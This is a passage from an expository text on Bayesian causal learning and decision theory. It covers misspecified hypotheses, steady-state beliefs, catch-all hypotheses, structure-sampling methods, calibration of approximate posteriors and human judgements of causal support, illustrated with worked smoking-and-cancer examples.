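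On evidential decision theory, the two claims seem to conflict. The overall probability that the machine runs well is an average of its probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely the agent is to perform that act. If doing nothing gives exactly the average and every other act gives less, the average must be lower than itself. Vassend doesn't assume that agents have credences about their own acts, only that such credences could be added consistently. But if the agent is certain to do nothing, the other acts have no weight in the average, and both claims can be true. The proof leaves out this case, so the argument applies only to agents that give some probability to interfering.

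Such an agent can reject Claim 1 and still reach the right decision. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that it will force the valve, its overall credence that the machine will run well is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. Doing nothing raises this to 0.95, so that is the best choice. Vassend objects that the agent can then no longer match its overall credence to the machine's record of running well 95% of the time, and must think about its own future acts before it can form a view of the machine. But that record comes from a period when nobody was forcing the valve, so the evidential theorist can still use it as good evidence for how the machine will run if left alone.

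Another reply is to add the agent's act to the graph as a variable, with doing nothing as one of its values, and condition on it. Vassend agrees that this produces the right decision, but argues that the reasoning depends on comparing the machine's distribution when left alone with its distribution when the agent acts on it, and that only causal ideas explain why the two differ. If evidential theorists could choose their conditional probabilities freely, they could set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)), and evidential and causal decision theory would no longer differ.

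Evidential theorists might also say that their theory is only about which acts are rational, so it needn't explain either claim. Vassend replies that people often lack the probabilities needed to calculate expected utilities and instead reason from claims like these. A complete theory, on this view, should be able to justify such claims. That demand is reasonable, but it concerns the explanation of good decisions. Vassend's example doesn't show that an evidential agent with sensible conditional probabilities would choose badly.

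Vassend also points out that interventionists tend to treat every decision as an intervention and overlook the option of not intervening. The agent in the running example can choose not to intervene by leaving its smoking to habit. If it is a typical member of the population, its risk of cancer is then 0.14 on both hypotheses, which makes this the only option whose risk doesn't depend on which graph is true. If smoking gives a pleasure of 10 and the agent has an even chance of smoking, leaving it to habit is worth 5 − 14 = −9, which is better than making itself abstain (−10.4) but worse than making itself smoke (−7.6).

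## What if none of the candidate structures is right?

The agent's distribution covers only the graphs it has thought of, and updating can't raise any other graph's credence above zero. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) note in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that the standard results about convergence to the truth apply only if the truth was among the hypotheses at the start. The smoking agent's credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are therefore conditional on one of its two hypotheses being true.

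### A population in which people differ

Suppose smoking harms 60% of people exactly as the direct hypothesis describes, and the other 40% follow the gene hypothesis. Both candidates are then false of the population. An experimenter forms 1,000 random pairs, and makes one member of each pair smoke and the other abstain. The expected numbers of cancers are:

| | Forced smokers | Forced abstainers |
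|---|---|---|
| Direct hypothesis | 200 | 80 |
| Gene hypothesis | 140 | 140 |
| Mixed population (the truth) | 176 | 104 |

The expected logarithm of the Bayes factor for the direct hypothesis, per pair, is:

0.176 ln(0.20/0.14) + 0.824 ln(0.80/0.86) + 0.104 ln(0.08/0.14) + 0.896 ln(0.92/0.86) ≈ 0.0054

Over 1,000 pairs this adds up to 5.4, which corresponds to a factor of about 220. The agent's credence in the direct hypothesis rises from 0.6 to 0.997, and would approach 1 with more pairs, because that hypothesis's predictions are closer to the true rates. If smoking harmed fewer than about 51% of people, the agent's credence in the gene hypothesis would approach 1 instead.

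The evidence has made the agent's predictions worse. Its original predictions of 0.176 and 0.104 were exactly right for this population, but now it predicts 0.20 and 0.08. If smoking gives a pleasure of 10, the agent has also switched from smoking to abstaining, which lowers expected utility by 2.8 for someone who doesn't know which group they belong to.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that posterior weights are calculated on the assumption that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data, so they stay spread out only while the data are too few to tell the hypotheses apart. In Minka's example, three imperfect classifiers would always be right if they voted with equal weights, but Bayesian averaging eventually puts all its weight on the one with the lowest error rate, even if the difference is only between 20% and 19.99%.

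A credence of 0.6 in one true graph should therefore move towards 0 or 1 as evidence comes in, while a belief that 60% of people follow that graph should not. To allow for a mixed population, an agent has to include it as a hypothesis. It could let m be the share of people whom smoking harms, so that the cancer rates are 0.14 + 0.06m for forced smokers and 0.14 − 0.06m for forced abstainers. With a uniform prior on m, it would estimate m from the results above at about 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Even an initial credence of 0.01 can be enough. If the agent had given that much to a population with m = 0.6 and divided the rest between its two original hypotheses as before, the same results would have raised it to about 0.80.

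The trial still can't show that people differ. A graph with all three arrows, in which smoking adds 7.2 percentage points to everyone's risk, can match the trial's results even among carriers and non-carriers separately. A survey that tests for the gene could help. In the mixed population, the cancer rate is 0.166 among non-carriers who choose to smoke, but 0.136 among non-carriers forced to smoke. If the gene were the only common cause of smoking and cancer, the two rates would be equal.

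Chance also matters more than the factor of 220 suggests. In about a quarter of trials with 1,000 pairs, the results would favour the gene hypothesis, and about one trial in ten would leave the agent more than 99% sure of it. With 10,000 pairs, the results would favour it in less than 2% of trials. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found the same pattern while investigating why Bayesian methods give implausibly high probabilities to evolutionary trees. They toss a fair coin and compare two false hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.42 and that it is 0.60. The first is less wrong, and with enough tosses the data favour it. But after 1,000 tosses, the second has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets.

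If the hypotheses are equally wrong, at 0.4 and 0.6, more data don't help. After a million tosses, the posterior for one of them is almost always above 0.99, and chance determines which. Yang and Zhu observe that strong support for the worse hypothesis arises when the two err in opposite directions, as the two smoking hypotheses do. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports similar overconfidence in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

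*Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that even if none of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses is true, its predictions can't do much worse overall than those of any one of them. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the smoking agent's total score can never fall more than ln(1/0.6), or about 0.5, below that of the direct hypothesis, however long the trial runs. But this guarantee covers only predictions, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that without a true hypothesis the posterior can oscillate forever and the agent may fail to identify the causal structure.

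### Evidence that the agent thought impossible

Sometimes the evidence contradicts every candidate outright. Suppose an agent is certain that only smoking causes lung cancer, and then meets a non-smoker who has it. Bayes' rule would require it to divide by zero. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern and colleagues deal with such cases by giving the agent a conditional probability system, which contains a separate probability distribution for every non-empty set of causal models. The distribution P_F gives the agent's credences if it learns that the true model is in the set F. There are two requirements:

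- P_F(F) = 1, so the agent accepts what it has learned.
- P_F(F″) = P_F′(F″) × P_F(F′), whenever F″ is a subset of F′ and F′ is a subset of F.

If the agent gives F′ a positive credence, the second requirement amounts to ordinary conditioning. If it gives F′ a credence of zero, both sides of the equation are zero, so the requirement doesn't constrain P_F′. The system can therefore include fallback beliefs that the agent's current credences don't determine.

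After an observation, the agent finds the set of models that could have produced it. If any of them already has positive credence, the agent updates as usual. If none does, it switches to the fallback distribution for that set and weights each model by how probable it made the observation. The agent that met the non-smoker with cancer might fall back to credences of 0.7 in smoking being one cause among several and 0.3 in the gene hypothesis. If both hypotheses put the risk for non-smokers at 0.08, the weighting would leave those credences unchanged.

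The agent can also keep some of its old beliefs when it uses the fallback. In one special case, the agent is sure of the graph but unsure of the mechanisms, and it abandons the graph only when no mechanisms on that graph could explain the data. An agent that gives every possible model a positive credence doesn't need a fallback.

Halpern and colleagues treat the fallback distributions as an analyst's description of how the agent would react, without assuming that the agent has thought about them in advance. These distributions avoid the division by zero, but they don't explain how an agent comes up with a better model or why it should prefer one replacement to another. The agent also switches to them only after seeing evidence that was impossible under the old models. In the mixed population, any person could get cancer or stay well under both smoking hypotheses, so no trial result would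 trigger the switch.

### Beliefs that stop changing

Halpern and colleagues define a steady state as a conditional probability system paired with an action. The action must be the best one given the agent's beliefs, counting what the agent expects to learn from it. It must also be an action whose possible results under the true model would all leave the agent's current credences unchanged. The action therefore remains the best, so the agent repeats it forever.

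The first example is an imaginary tribe, the Aitions, who perform a ritual before dawn every day because they are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. They assign a value of 9 to a day with both the ritual and a sunrise, and 0 to a day with neither. The sun rises every morning as their model predicts, so their beliefs never change. Skipping the ritual once would refute the model, but they see no reason to try.

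A little doubt might not be enough to make the tribe skip the ritual. Suppose that a sunrise is worth 10 units, the ritual costs 1, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. Continuing the ritual forever is worth 90. Skipping it once is worth 100 if the sun rises anyway, since the tribe can then drop the ritual, and 81 if it doesn't, provided they can resume the ritual the next day. Skipping is worthwhile only if their credence that the sun would rise anyway is above 9/19, or about 0.47. If the daily factor were 0.99 instead, a credence above about 0.08 would be enough.

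The second example is a story about a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty leads people to hunt cobras, which reduces the cobra population. He overlooks that people can breed cobras to collect the money. He values the status quo at −2 and expects the bounty to bring −1, but the cobra population grows and the result is −5. He can't explain this with his model, so he switches to his fallback beliefs. Under those beliefs he withdraws the bounty, which is also a steady state.

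Neither the governor nor the tribe set out to test anything, but only the governor learned, because he happened to prefer the action that exposed his mistake. His recovery also depends on Halpern and colleagues' choice to make the true model the one he falls back on. If he had blamed a wet season instead, he might have kept paying.

If the context never varies and the agent's conditional probability system covers the true model, repeatedly choosing the best action always leads to a steady state, because each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models. This argument fails when outcomes involve chance, as the third example shows.

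An agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, left and right. Under one of its models, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%. Under the other, the figures are reversed. Both actions actually succeed half the time. While the agent chooses right, each success multiplies the odds of the first model by 1.5 and each failure halves them, so one success and one failure together multiply the odds by 0.75. Eventually the agent comes to favour the second model and switches to left, where the same thing happens in reverse, so it switches infinitely often. Either model can produce any sequence of successes and failures, so the agent never falls back on other beliefs.

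The switching does no harm in itself, because the two actions are equally good. But the agent always expects its preferred action to succeed at least 62.5% of the time. If a third action were known to succeed 60% of the time, the agent would never choose it, and would keep succeeding only 50% of the time.

Economists use a weaker notion of stability, the Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In this equilibrium, the agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and it gives probability only to the models that best fit the data this action produces, even if that fit is poor. According to *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), a key finding in this literature is that if an agent committed to a wrong model settles into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

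In the mixed population, for example, suppose a smoker's pleasure is worth 10 and an agent certain of the direct hypothesis makes everyone in its care abstain. It observes a cancer rate of 0.104, which fits the 0.08 predicted by the direct hypothesis better than the 0.14 predicted by the gene hypothesis. It therefore stays certain and keeps making the wrong choice.

An agent can get stuck even when the truth is on its list. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study an agent that learns how an outcome depends on its own action:

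outcome = α + β × action + noise

The agent has a Gaussian prior that excludes no values of α and β, and it updates correctly. Suppose an advertiser's true baseline sales are 4 and each unit of advertising adds 3, but it believes that the baseline is 6 and each unit adds 2. If x units of advertising cost x²/2, it will buy 2 units. It then expects sales of 6 + 2 × 2 = 10, and gets 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 on average. The results therefore give it no reason to buy 3 units, which would be better.

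Kaji and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the advertiser almost never escapes, even though small changes in its beliefs change how much it buys. A small revision changes the action slightly, which produces even less information, and learning dies out before the agent reaches the truth. The theorem covers agents that maximise immediate payoffs and agents that follow many rules of thumb, but not agents that value information. It concerns the strength of an effect in a known structure, so a complete list of graphs would not prevent the problem. The advertiser needs some variation in its spending that its own beliefs don't determine, as in a randomised trial.

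### Suspecting that something is missing

The agents in these examples are always certain that the truth is among their current models, even after repeated surprises. Halpern and colleagues therefore add a device for an agent that suspects it has missed something but can't say what. For each action a, it has a credence ξ(a) that the outcome will be one that none of its models can explain. It also has a single number v*, its guess at the value of making such a discovery. It then evaluates the action as:

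value(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (value of a on the agent's current models)

A further rule determines how ξ changes with experience. In an introspective steady state, the agent's suspicions, beliefs and action must all stop changing.

The device can justify skipping a ritual. Suppose, with the earlier figures and a discount of 0.9, that v* is 100, the value of sunrises without rituals, and that the tribe drops its suspicion if the sun fails to rise. Skipping the ritual is then worthwhile if ξ is above 0.47. This threshold is the same as before, so the tribe makes the same choice as if it had put that credence on the missing model, without having to describe the model. But the tribe has to put a value on a discovery it can't describe, and its choice depends heavily on that value. If ξ were only 0.05, v* would have to exceed 261 to justify skipping the ritual, well above what the tribe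 could gain by learning the truth.

Using one v* for every action is also crude, because a surprise from skipping a ritual and a surprise from eating an unknown berry are unlikely to be equally good. An agent that expects discoveries to be bad will set v* low and avoid unfamiliar actions, which makes it less likely to find its mistake. The method also applies only to outcomes the current models rule out. The switching example and the mixed population have no such outcomes, so even an agent with perfectly accurate suspicions would set ξ to zero in those cases.

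An agent may also leave out a variable without suspecting it. In *Modeling uncertainty, unawareness, and underspecification among Structural Causal Models*, Snider and Franke describe three people who hear that if Alex buys a turtle, Charlie will be upset. Sam asks how so, Nat says "good to know", and Gal asks whether Charlie would be jealous. All three accept the claim, and Sam and Nat might consider the same causal models possible. Nat asks nothing because he doesn't distinguish between those models.

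Snider and Franke represent unawareness by dividing the possible models into cells, each made up of models the person can't tell apart. If every cell contains some models where a proposition is true and some where it is false, the person is unaware of that proposition. Any belief the person has in it is implicit, while beliefs in propositions the person is aware of are explicit. Two people might both draw S → C with no gene, one because they considered the gene and rejected it, and the other because they never thought of genes. Only the first explicitly believes that the gene is irrelevant.

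Snider and Franke also treat each graph as underspecified, standing for a family of more detailed graphs that agree with everything it shows. For example, an alarm clock can be a single variable until someone needs to know how it works inside. Some omissions are therefore harmless. An agent that discovers the role of tar can add it between smoking and cancer and keep its predictions about what would happen if people were made to abstain. If it instead discovers a common cause of smoking and cancer, it may have to give up those predictions. Snider and Franke's model describes one person at one moment, using sets of possible models without probabilities. It doesn't cover how the person should revise their beliefs after becoming aware of something new.

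An agent that allows for hidden variables must also decide how many to allow. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) suggests that the agent could apply Occam's razor and accept hidden variables only when the data require them. This would be risky in the smoking case. An arrow from smoking to cancer explains the correlation without any hidden variable, so the agent would discard the gene hypothesis before anyone had tested it.

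### Reserving credence for "none of these"

An agent can instead reserve some credence for a catch-all hypothesis that none of its explicit hypotheses is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five dishes for Salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 3.2 million. But the result is improbable even on that hypothesis (0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000), and she begins to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated.

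When she thinks of this possibility, she takes some credence from the catch-all and gives it to the new hypothesis. Suppose she decides that contamination deserved an initial credence of 0.001, with the rest divided equally between the other two. Contaminated strips would certainly make all five tests positive, so her credence in contamination rises to about 0.86. The odds between the two old hypotheses stay at 3.2 million to one.

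The catch-all is harder to update. To work out how far five positive tests should raise its probability, the inspector would need to know how probable those results are if none of her hypotheses is true, and "none of these" is too vague to give that probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn's "vocal" version keeps symbols for the unknown quantities, which then appear in every posterior. Their "silent" version gives only probabilities conditional on the current list. If a new hypothesis gets a posterior of p, the silent agent multiplies the posteriors of all the others by 1 − p.

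Keeping the old ratios can have odd effects on an agent's credence in causal claims. If the smoking agent thinks of the chain G → S → C and gives it 0.1, its credence falls to 0.54 in the direct hypothesis and 0.36 in the gene hypothesis. Smoking also causes cancer on the chain, so the agent's credence that smoking causes cancer rises from 0.60 to 0.64 just because it has thought of another way this could be true. Evan Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) shows that a rule of this kind places almost no constraint on an agent that discovers a wholly new dimension of the world, such as a variable it had never considered.

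Sterkenburg and de Heide find that an agent that keeps adding hypotheses to its list may never converge on the truth, even after it adds the true one. Someone can always propose a false hypothesis made to fit all the past data, and an endless series of these can keep taking credence from the true one. Their solution is to limit the priors of new hypotheses and to treat each one as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did, so that it gets no credit for fitting old evidence.

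This restores a guarantee of convergence but removes the inspector's reason for suspecting her strips. Her credence in contamination would stay at 0.001 after the five positive tests, and she would need five more to raise it above one half. She could learn faster by testing a strip on something she knows is clean. Refusing credit seems right for hypotheses designed around the data, but it seems too strict for her, because contamination is an ordinary idea that she could have had beforehand.

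### Slowing down and checking predictions

Another precaution is to update less strongly, by raising the probability of the data under each structure to a power below 1. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) tests a method that chooses this power from the data. The method did slightly worse than standard updating when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong, although the paper describes the wrong case as "evilly chosen". A fixed power only delays the false certainty. With a power of one half, the factor of 220 in the smoking trial would shrink to about 15, but 2,000 pairs would bring it back to 220.

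The agent can also test, without comparing it to a rival, whether its favourite hypothesis predicts the data well enough. In the trial with 1,000 pairs, 176 smokers and 104 abstainers got cancer, while the direct hypothesis predicted 200 and 80. If that hypothesis were true, results at least this far from its predictions would occur in only about 1 trial in 300. For the gene hypothesis, the figure is about 1 in 47,000. Both hypotheses therefore predicted the data badly, which the posterior of 0.997 does not show.

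The check can't identify the missing graph, and it needs a large trial. With 100 pairs and the same cancer rates, deviations this large would occur more than half the time even if the direct hypothesis were true. An ordinary survey of the mixed population would also need to test for the gene. Without that test, both false hypotheses would pass however many people took part, because both correctly predict that 20% of smokers and 8% of non-smokers would have cancer.

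## How do computers and people cope with so many possible graphs?

The agent in the running example compares two or three hypotheses. An agent that wanted to consider every causal graph would soon have too many to score. Each pair of variables can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or none, and forbidding cycles removes only some of the combinations:

| Variables | Combinations of pair states | Causal graphs | Orderings of the variables |
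|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 25 | 6 |
| 4 | 729 | 543 | 24 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 29,281 | 120 |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²¹ | about 4 × 10¹⁸ | 3,628,800 |

A computer that scored a million graphs a second would need about 130,000 years to score every possible graph of ten variables. Scoring only the graphs the agent cares about wouldn't give their probabilities, because Bayes' rule divides each graph's score by the total for all of them. Comparing two graphs is still easy because the total cancels, and most approximations use this.

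### Changing one arrow at a time

One common method wanders among the graphs and records where it has been:

1. Start with any causal graph.
2. Propose a small change at random: add, delete or reverse one arrow. Reject any change that would create a cycle.
3. Divide the new graph's score (its prior times its marginal likelihood) by the current graph's score. If the ratio is 1 or more, accept the change. If it is less than 1, accept with that probability. (The ratio needs a correction if a change and its reverse are not equally likely to be proposed.)
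4. Record the current graph, whether or not it changed, and go back to step 2.

In the long run, the sampler spends a share of its time on each graph equal to that graph's posterior probability. In the example of ten smokers and ten non-smokers, S → C, C → S and no arrow have equal prior probabilities. The data favour an arrow over no arrow by a factor of about 5.4, so the sampler always accepts a proposal to add an arrow and accepts a proposal to delete one about 18% of the time. It therefore spends about 8% of its time on the graph with no arrow, which matches the earlier credence of 0.92 in dependence.

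Sampling can take a very long time. Deleting a well-supported arrow can make a graph 236,000 times less probable. If every route from one good graph to an equally good one passes through a graph that improbable, the sampler will hardly ever get from one to the other. In *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation*, a sampler of this kind accepted 1.6% of its proposals on a network of 15 variables and about 0.6% on networks of 60 to 100. Successive graphs are nearly identical, so a run contains far fewer independent draws than steps. For the arrows the researchers tracked, 6,000 steps were equivalent to about one independent draw with 20 variables and almost none with 40 or more.

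Accepting more proposals didn't solve this. Extra moves that reversed arrows within an equivalence class raised the acceptance rate on the 15-variable network from 1.6% to 9.1%, but the number of independent draws stayed around 90. A common convergence check also didn't reveal the problem, because separate runs agreed almost perfectly on how well their graphs scored, even at network sizes where the sampler was barely exploring the arrows.

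Rare possibilities are also hard to sample. If the posterior probability that some effect is very large is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 independent draws will contain one graph with such an effect on average, and often none. Zhang, Van den Broeck and Wang (2026), in *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints*, work towards the large effect in stages. At each stage they take a population of sampled graphs with their causal strengths, keep those with the largest effects, copy them, and change the copies at random without letting the effect fall below the smallest one kept. If three stages each keep a tenth of the population, the estimated probability of an effect above the final threshold is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. In tests on eight variables, ordinary samplers found no examples of the most extreme effects, while the staged method still gave stable estimates. With 32 variables,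 its estimates for extreme effects varied much more between runs when it proposed single-arrow changes without using the data than when the data guided its proposals.

### Sampling orderings

Friedman and Koller (2003), in *Being Bayesian About Network Structure*, sample orderings of the variables instead of graphs. An ordering limits which variables can cause which, because arrows can only point from earlier variables to later ones. There are far fewer orderings than graphs, and similar orderings tend to have similar scores, so a sampler is less likely to get stuck.

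An ordering is also easy to score. Once it is fixed, no choice of direct causes can create a cycle, so the agent can consider each variable separately:

P(data | ordering) = ∏ Σ score(variable, direct causes)

For each variable, the formula adds up the scores of all the sets of earlier variables that could be its direct causes, where each score includes the prior for that set. It then multiplies these sums together. With ten variables, about 35 trillion graphs fit any one ordering, but the formula needs only 1,023 scores, because the number of possible sets doubles with each variable, from one for the first to 512 for the tenth. After sampling an ordering, the agent can draw a graph that fits it by choosing the direct causes of one variable at a time.

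The drawback is that one graph can fit several orderings, as Chikahara also notes. If the agent treats all orderings as equally likely beforehand, it favours graphs that fit many of them. Of the three equivalent graphs in the earlier example, the chain exercise → mood → sleep and its reverse each fit only one ordering. The graph in which mood affects both exercise and sleep fits two, because exercise and sleep can come in either order after mood. An agent that should give each graph a probability of 1/3 therefore gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. It expects an extra hour of exercise to add 3 minutes of sleep instead of 4, and more data won't correct this.

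The agent could divide each sampled graph's weight by the number of orderings it fits, but counting those orderings is slow for large graphs. Partition samplers avoid this counting by grouping the variables into layers, defined so that each graph fits exactly one arrangement of layers.

### Training a network on simulated cases

An agent that only wants to predict the result of an intervention can skip the posterior over graphs. Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, train a neural network to go straight from observations to the prediction. Each training case takes four steps:

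1. Draw a causal graph from the prior, then a mechanism for each variable.
2. Simulate between 50 and 750 observations from this model.
3. Choose a variable at random, set it to various values, and simulate the results, for 1,000 simulated cases in all.
4. Show the network the observations and the intervention, and adjust it to give a higher probability to what happened to some other variable.

The network is trained without being given the graph behind each case, so its predictions come to average over graphs. Suppose the simulator used the running example, with the direct hypothesis in 60% of cases and the gene hypothesis in 40%, and recorded only smoking and cancer. The observations would look the same under both hypotheses, and overall 17.6% of people forced to smoke would get cancer. If the network predicts p, its average score is 0.176 ln p + 0.824 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p =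 0.176, the same prediction the agent reached earlier by averaging over the two hypotheses.

Dhir and colleagues first tested the network on two variables with linear effects and Gaussian noise, where they could calculate the correct Bayesian prediction. The network's predictions approached the correct one as the number of observations grew, even when the direction of the arrow was impossible to learn from observation. In that case the predictions correctly stayed some distance from the true effect, and five interventional samples brought them closer to it.

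They then compared it with methods that estimate a distribution over graphs and average, and with one that selects a single graph. The scores measure how little probability a method gave to the results of the interventions, so lower is better. Each is a mean over 100 simulated datasets:

| Data | Trained network | Best method that averages over graphs | Single graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, smooth random curves | 564 | 629 | 749 |
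| 3 variables, neural-network mechanisms | 528 | 588 | 816 |
| 20 variables | 660 | 686 | 943 |
| 40 variables | 666 | 683 | 986 |

The method that used a single graph did worst in every row, which supports averaging, although it also differed from the others in how it estimated the mechanisms. The trained network's advantage depends on training with the right kind of mechanism. A network trained only on neural-network mechanisms scored 678 on the smooth curves, worse than all the methods that averaged over graphs. Training on both kinds lowered the score to 584. The simulator serves as the prior, so leaving a mechanism out of it is like leaving a hypothesis off an agent's list.

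On measurements of 11 proteins in human cells, the network scored 999 and its strongest rival 1,001, with standard errors above 100, so the real data showed no difference between them. The training also assumed no hidden common causes. When Dhir and colleagues hid one during testing, the network's predictions did not converge to the truth even with more observations. The network outputs only predictions, so an agent using it would learn nothing about which arrows were responsible for them.

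### Can an agent trust the approximate probabilities?

An agent's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the arrows it gives a probability of 0.7 are in the true graph. An exact posterior is calibrated on average when the agent's prior matches the process that generates the problems. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026), which is about Bayesian statistics in general, points out that an approximate posterior may not be calibrated even then. It proposes widening the posterior's intervals until they pass a test on simulated data.

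For causal graphs, the Laplace approximation paper reports a direct check. It simulated data from twelve random graphs with 25 variables each, which gives 7,200 possible arrows, and compared the sampler's probabilities with the truth:

| Probability given to the arrow | Possible arrows | Average probability given | Share that existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 7,046 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
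| 0.4 to 0.6 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 109 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The paper concludes that probabilities near 0 and 1 can be trusted and that those in between need caution, but the top row needs caution too. Before rounding, 1.8% of its 7,046 arrows existed. That is about 127 real arrows, compared with roughly 102 in the bottom row, so the sampler gave over half of the real arrows a probability near zero. About 3.3% of all possible arrows existed, so a very low probability from this sampler reduced the chance that an arrow was real by less than half. The priors and the limited data, rather than the sampling, may explain some of this, but the paper also found that its sampler missed about half the arrows of a 20-variable network, partly because it ran out of time to explore.

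On very small graphs, researchers can check an approximation against a full enumeration. Zhang and colleagues did this for ten problems with four variables and 1,000 observations each, estimating the probability that one variable had a large effect on another. Most methods came close to the exact answer. The exception, DiBS, overestimated the probabilities by orders of magnitude. DiBS is a 2021 method that uses gradients to move a set of candidate graphs towards the posterior. Yet a version of it with smooth random curves was within 3% of the best averaging method in Dhir and colleagues' first comparison. So an approximation can predict typical results about as well as its rivals but be far off about rare ones.

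Other methods choose a family of distributions over graphs and tune it to resemble the posterior. The usual tuning tends to concentrate probability on one cluster of good graphs and miss the others. Zinage tested a method designed to reduce this failure on linear problems with ten variables and ten arrows, which are small enough that every graph equivalent to the true one can be listed. On average the method gave some probability to only 6% of those graphs, whereas an exact posterior that scored equivalent graphs equally would have given some to all of them.

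The usual scores for single arrows may not reveal this failure. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between an arrow's probability and the truth (1 if it exists, 0 if not). When Zinage removed the part of the method that represents how arrows depend on one another, the Brier score on a 20-variable problem barely changed, from 0.077 to 0.078. But on the ten-variable problems, the share of equivalent graphs with any probability fell from 6% to zero. Separate probabilities don't show which arrows go together, as with the gene's two arrows in the running example.

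Zinage also compared six methods on the protein data, taking an accepted network with 18 arrows as the truth. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.153 to 0.185, where lower is better, and Zinage's own method had the worst. Knowing only the number of arrows in the accepted network, one could give each of the 110 possible arrows a probability of 18/110 and score 0.137, better than all six methods. The methods did rank the arrows somewhat better than chance, and the accepted network may contain errors. On simulated data, Zinage's method had lower Brier scores than its rivals at most sample sizes.

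An agent that calculates its posterior exactly can still be misled if its graphs omit a common cause. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* calculates exact posteriors for simulated systems with five variables and 5,000 observations, then adds a hidden cause of two variables that have no arrow between them. In linear Gaussian models, adding a false arrow between the two starts to improve a graph's score once their correlation, given the direct causes already in the graph, exceeds about √(ln N / N), where N is the sample size. This threshold is about 0.21 for 100 observations and 0.04 for 5,000, so weaker hidden causes become misleading as the sample grows.

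The surrounding arrows affect what the agent would notice. In one group of graphs, the hidden cause raised the false arrow's average probability from 0.02 to 0.83, while the real arrows stayed at about 0.86, so the agent would see no sign of a problem. In another group, the false arrow destroyed a collider, which made more graphs equivalent. The false arrow's probability was 0.61, and the real arrows' probability fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so the agent would at least see that it had become less sure.

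Even if the probabilities are accurate, keeping every arrow with a probability above one half can produce a cycle, as the three experts' majority vote did. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a safer summary, which is the sampled graph with the smallest average distance from all the others. The paper also recommends reporting calibration and failure rates alongside accuracy. It warns that simulated data can contain clues to the order of the variables that real data may lack, such as variances that grow along the arrows.

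### How people judge whether an arrow exists

People learn about causes without a computer, often from a handful of cases. To model how they judge whether an arrow exists, as distinct from how strong it is, Griffiths and Tenenbaum proposed a measure called causal support, the logarithm of a Bayes factor:

support = ln [P(data | background → effect ← cause) / P(data | background → effect)]

Both graphs include background causes, which produce the effect with an unknown probability w₀. In the first graph, the candidate cause also produces the effect, with an unknown probability w₁ and independently of the background causes, so the effect occurs with probability w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁ when the candidate cause is present. The measure averages over w₀ and w₁, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely.

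Unlike the earlier scores, causal support assumes that a cause can only make the effect more likely. For James Currie's fever patients, the Bayes factor for an arrow from cold water to recovery is 0.71 without this assumption and 2.6 with it.

Strength and support come apart most clearly when the effect is equally common with and without the cause. The difference between the rates is then zero, and so is Cheng's causal power unless the effect always occurs, when power is undefined. Support still varies:

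| Effect with the cause | Effect without the cause | Bayes factor for an arrow | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | −0.70 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.11 | −2.20 |

If the effect never occurs, even when the cause is present, that is good evidence that the cause doesn't produce it. But if the effect always occurs, even without the cause, the data can't show whether the cause produces it. People's ratings follow the same pattern. When the effect is equally common with and without the cause, people rate the cause lower as the effect becomes rarer, which a measure of causal strength alone doesn't explain.

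Strength and support also differ in how they respond to sample size. If one treated case shows the effect and one untreated case doesn't, the estimated strength is 1 and the Bayes factor is 2. With eight of each, the estimated strength is still 1, but the Bayes factor is about 3,000. In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's experiments, people's judgements were sensitive to sample size, and support also predicted their judgements from incomplete tables and from rates of events over time. Support fitted several earlier datasets better than either measure of strength. These results concern a single possible arrow, so people had only two graphs to compare. People may still judge strength when a question is worded that way.

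### Reasoning from an effect back to its cause

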